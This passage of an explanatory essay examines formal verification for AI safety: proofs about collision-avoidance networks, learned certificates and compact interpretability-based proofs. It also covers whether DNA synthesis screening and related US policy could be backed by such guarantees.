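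This method resembles the backup controllers in Britain's Safeguarded AI programme, except that the proof is completed before use and nothing has to intervene during operation. Teuber and colleagues applied it to networks that give aircraft vertical advice. They proved some scenarios safe for unlimited time, and in others they mapped every region where the networks could give unsafe advice. Engineers could use these maps to retrain the networks or to decide where a backup should take over. The method depends on a correct model of the vehicle's motion and on a proven envelope.

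### Learned certificates

When nobody has worked out an envelope by hand, training can sometimes produce a substitute, such as a barrier function or a Lyapunov function. A barrier function draws a boundary around a set of states, and a verifier has to prove that every state inside the boundary is safe and that the controller never takes the system across it from inside. A Lyapunov function is a quantity that falls at every step until the system settles at its target. If a controller halves a drone's distance x from its target every second, x² is a Lyapunov function because it falls to a quarter of its value each second. The supermartingale certificates that Safeguarded AI funds extend this idea to systems with randomness.

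Researchers can train one network as the controller and another as the certificate. A verifier then checks one step from every possible state, and the check fails if the training went wrong.

The 2026 competition included both kinds of certificate. Three verifiers settled all 12 questions about barrier-like certificates, finding six valid and six invalid. The questions covered control tasks with two to six state variables and networks with at most 4,000 parameters. Two verifiers settled all 80 questions about Lyapunov certificates for a simplified quadcopter, but no other verifier settled more than nine. A small neural network trained to approximate the physics represented the quadcopter's motion. The certificates therefore apply to that approximation, and someone would have to bound its error before relying on them in flight.

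Verification is harder still for motion in continuous time. In 2024, Teuber and colleagues reported that verification of learned barrier certificates had not scaled beyond simple linear controllers in that setting.

### Compact proofs

Verifiers such as Reluplex treat a network as a large set of inequalities, without using any knowledge of how it solves its task. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out from a network's parameters what algorithm it has learned. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) used such explanations to shorten proofs.

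Researchers studied small transformers, the type of network behind language models, that had learned to pick the largest of several numbers. Running such a network on every input would prove how accurate it is, but with four numbers and 64 possible values for each, that takes about 16.8 million runs. If researchers know that the network gives the largest number the most weight and then copies it, they can calculate how far each of these steps could go wrong and prove a minimum accuracy with much less computation.

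Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on networks trained from 151 random starting points. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the network, and more faithful explanations gave better guarantees. The main obstacle was the part of each network that looked like noise. A short proof has to assume the worst about every error from this part and add the errors up, even if most of them cancel out in practice. In a larger network, with more steps, the total could easily grow until the guarantee was worthless.

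The proofs also concern average accuracy, which is a weak guarantee for a system like ACAS Xu. A network proven to be 99 percent accurate could still give the wrong advice in every encounter where correct advice is needed to prevent a collision.

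## Screening DNA orders for dangerous designs

A DNA design can be dangerous even if it works as its designer intended, unlike a collision avoidance network, which is dangerous only when it gives bad advice. DNA carries genetic information as a sequence of four kinds of chemical units called nucleotides, usually written as letters. A laboratory can order a particular sequence from a company or make it on a benchtop synthesiser. ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, a page from the US health department, warns that better synthesis technology and openly available genetic data could help people with harmful aims obtain dangerous sequences. Companies therefore screen orders before they make the DNA.

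### Two proposals that need different proofs

In their 2024 position paper on guaranteed-safe AI, Dalrymple and colleagues make two separate proposals about DNA. One is for synthesisers that "provably cannot synthesize certain pathogens". They count this among the easier tasks, which need no complex specification or world model, and refer readers to Tegmark and Omohundro for details.

The other proposal is an AI "bioengineering agent" that accepts a sequence only if it can verify that the risk of harmful applications stays below a conservative limit. Its world model would describe how the structure of molecules relates to disease. Its specification requires the agent to reject sequences that people could use to produce pathogens, toxic chemicals or other harmful substances, and to accept sequences that could benefit human health.

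The first proposal needs a proof about text, which is ordinary software verification. An order is a string of letters, the list of forbidden sequences is finite, and a program can decide whether an order matches anything on the list. The specification could require the machine to refuse any order that does. A proof could cover every possible order, including all 4^50 (about 10^30) sequences of just 50 letters. It would not show that the list is complete or that an unlisted sequence is harmless.

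The second proposal needs a proof about how DNA affects living bodies and how people will use it. Part of a dangerous virus's genetic sequence might help one laboratory develop a vaccine and someone else do harm. The first half of the specification requires rejecting such a sequence, and the second half requires accepting it. Even a perfect model of biology would not resolve this conflict, because the risk depends partly on who receives the DNA. Dropping the second half would remove the conflict, but then a machine that refused every order would satisfy the specification, much like the sorting program that returns an empty list.

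### Can anyone specify biological harm?

Andrew Dickson's criticism of the framework uses DNA as a main example. Dickson points out that a sequence can cause harm in many different ways, and that even the narrow question of whether a new virus is harmful to humans is extremely difficult to answer. Dickson thinks a precise prediction would require a physical simulation of the virus and a human body over several years.

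We are far from being able to simulate a human body. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single cell with 2 billion atoms. They chose a minimal cell to keep the task manageable. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, which are much more complex. A simulation would also need to know the body's starting state. Researchers at Google spent years mapping about a millionth of a human brain and produced 1,400 terabytes of data. At that rate, mapping a whole brain would produce about 1.4 billion terabytes.

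Dickson's standard is stricter than it needs to be, since a model can support a safety limit without simulating every cell. Doctors, for example, rely on drug dose limits that come from trials. But trials provide evidence about substances already tested, and the proposed agent would have to judge new ones. When physics cannot determine whether a molecule is toxic, Dalrymple and colleagues would infer the missing facts from data and allow cautiously for uncertainty. If that caution meant relying on the most pessimistic plausible theory, as Bengio's 2024 guardrail does, the agent would probably reject many harmless designs because nobody understood them well enough.

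Dickson doubts that a weaker guarantee would be easier to obtain. A proof that gave 50 percent confidence would probably need almost as much modelling as one that gave nearly 100 percent, because both would have to represent how the sequence affects the body. This is plausible for proofs, though not for estimates in general. A biologist can often recognise that a sequence is probably dangerous because it resembles a known dangerous one. That judgement is useful but does not put a sound bound on the risk.

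In the discussion of Dickson's post, a supporter of verified software reached a similar conclusion for a different reason. The commenter considers proving a DNA sequence safe much harder than proving that a program will never damage anything else on the internet, since the proof would have to rule out every indirect effect on human biology. This objection is stronger than the one about simulations because, even with faster computers, someone would still have to describe everything that the sequence might damage.

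Another commenter replied that Dickson had attacked a proposal nobody made, because the 2024 paper covers only narrower questions, such as whether a machine can make certain pathogens. That is a fair defence of the first proposal, but it doesn't apply to the bioengineering agent, which needs a limit on harmful applications in general. It also doesn't apply to Tegmark and Omohundro's 2023 paper, which calls for design software that releases a design only if it is "provably safe for humans".

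### Omohundro's reply

Omohundro agreed with Dickson that AI cannot yet tell whether a DNA sequence is harmful, and proposed proving something simpler, that a synthesiser would make a sequence only if it came with a digital signature from an authorised body. A digital signature is a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The signature might come from a government database of safe sequences or from a committee that oversees new research. If the machine detected tampering, it would delete its cryptographic keys.

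The theorem would then be that the machine never makes an unsigned sequence. It would make only sequences that someone has approved, rather than the usual default of making anything not on a list of forbidden sequences. Omohundro thinks that whoever creates a system should have to show that it is safe, and that people should not be exposed to systems whose safety is unclear.

The reply works for the machine, since the theorem is precise and involves no biology. But whoever signs the sequences must still judge whether they are harmful. If a committee approves a dangerous sequence by mistake, the machine will make it and the theorem will still be true. The committee would also limit how much an AI could contribute. An AI might design thousands of new sequences in a day, but none would be on a list of known safe ones, so experts would have to assess them before anyone could make them.

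The hardware is not ready either. Tegmark and Omohundro's paper lists as future research how to describe physical devices, including DNA synthesisers, accurately enough to prove things about them, and how to prove that a device would detect every physically possible attack. Verifying the software that checks signatures is a much smaller task, and current methods are probably good enough for it.

### How companies screen orders

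Companies began to coordinate screening before governments required it. In 2009 leading firms formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed on a common procedure, which they updated in 2017. According to The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*, the procedure covers checks on sequences and customers, record keeping, and when to alert the authorities.

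Software first compares each order with known "sequences of concern", which are linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. If it finds a match, a specialist examines what the sequence does and whether the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. The company also checks who the customer is. It can then fill the order, ask for more information, or refuse or report it.

The matching rule can be quite exact. Under the American framework of 2024, a sequence was of concern if its best match belonged to an agent on a government control list, unless the sequence was identical to one found in an unregulated organism or toxin. A computer can apply this rule without understanding harm. However, according to a summary by the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, companies could choose their own screening software, so two companies might have reached different answers about the same order. A formal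 specification would have to require one method and one set of reference data.

Signature Science's *Inter-Tool Analysis of a NIST Dataset* compares several screening software tools on the same dataset from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Such tests can measure how often a tool flags sequences that experts have classified as dangerous, and how often it wrongly flags harmless ones. They reveal much less about sequences whose effects are unknown, because there is no right answer to check the tool's result against.

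The biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio hopes that by 2030 more than 80 percent of companies that sell synthetic DNA or benchtop machines will screen both orders and customers, and that 90 percent of providers will correctly identify sequences of concern in realistic tests (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). The second figure is a share of providers, not of sequences, so it doesn't limit the probability that a dangerous order gets through. Both goals are far more modest than proving that a machine never makes a listed sequence.

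Sentinel Bio also wants companies and governments to limit what they disclose so that attackers cannot easily tell which providers might let an order through. This conflicts with one attraction of guaranteed-safe AI, since Dalrymple and colleagues want specifications that every party can audit, so that nobody has to trust anyone else. In DNA screening, full disclosure could help attackers, so the public might have to trust a smaller group of auditors.

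### The current rules

The US government first published voluntary screening guidance in 2010 and revised it in 2023. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) explains that one executive order made screening a condition of federal funding, and another reversed this in 2025.

On November 5, 2026 the White House issued a replacement, which takes full effect in October 2027. The non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative sets out the main requirements in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from certified suppliers. The suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides with a tool that NIST has verified, check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least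 eight years.

NIST will maintain the list of sequences of concern and the algorithm for identifying them. A formal proof could use these as a definite reference, although the policy relies on testing. NIST will test the screening tools and the suppliers' procedures for weaknesses, whereas the earlier system let companies vouch for themselves. Institutions that break the rules can lose their funding immediately and be ineligible for more for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole institution.

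The rule for benchtop machines is close to Omohundro's idea. A machine may run a job only if a verified screening tool has authorised it, except for limited offline use under conditions that NIST has verified. The main difference is that Omohundro's signature would mean a responsible body considers the sequence safe, whereas a screening tool's authorisation mainly means the tool found no sequence of concern. The policy also doesn't require a mathematical proof that the machine will follow the rule.

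The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. Suppliers with both covered and uncovered customers may choose to screen everyone, but those with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening. A future administration could also change the policy, and NIST's work depends on its budget. NTI wants Congress to combine two existing bills into a law that covers all suppliers and has NIST test screening tools, including on AI-designed sequences. In June 2026, researchers, security experts and former White House officials called for mandatory screening in an open letter, GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

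Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, compares the American screening effort with parallel initiatives in the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand. Hopkins argues that American rules could spread screening abroad without a treaty, because foreign suppliers would have to screen orders to keep selling in the United States.

### What each method can assure

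| Method | What it can assure | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Automated screening | A measured detection rate for known sequences of concern | Sequences unlike those in the test |
| Expert review | An informed judgement about the sequence and the customer's purpose | Human error, with no proven limit on the risk |
| Proof about the machine | It never makes a listed sequence, or never makes an unsigned one | Whether the list or the approvals are right, and whether the hardware matches its description |
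| Hoped-for proof about harm | The risk from a sequence stays below a stated limit | Whether the models of biology and of people's behaviour are right; no adequate ones exist |

Of these methods, only expert review can currently weigh a new design's possible effects together with the customer's reasons for wanting it. It is also the slowest, and AI could greatly increase the number of designs that need it. A proof about the machine could ensure that it makes only sequences the experts have approved, but would not reduce the experts' work.
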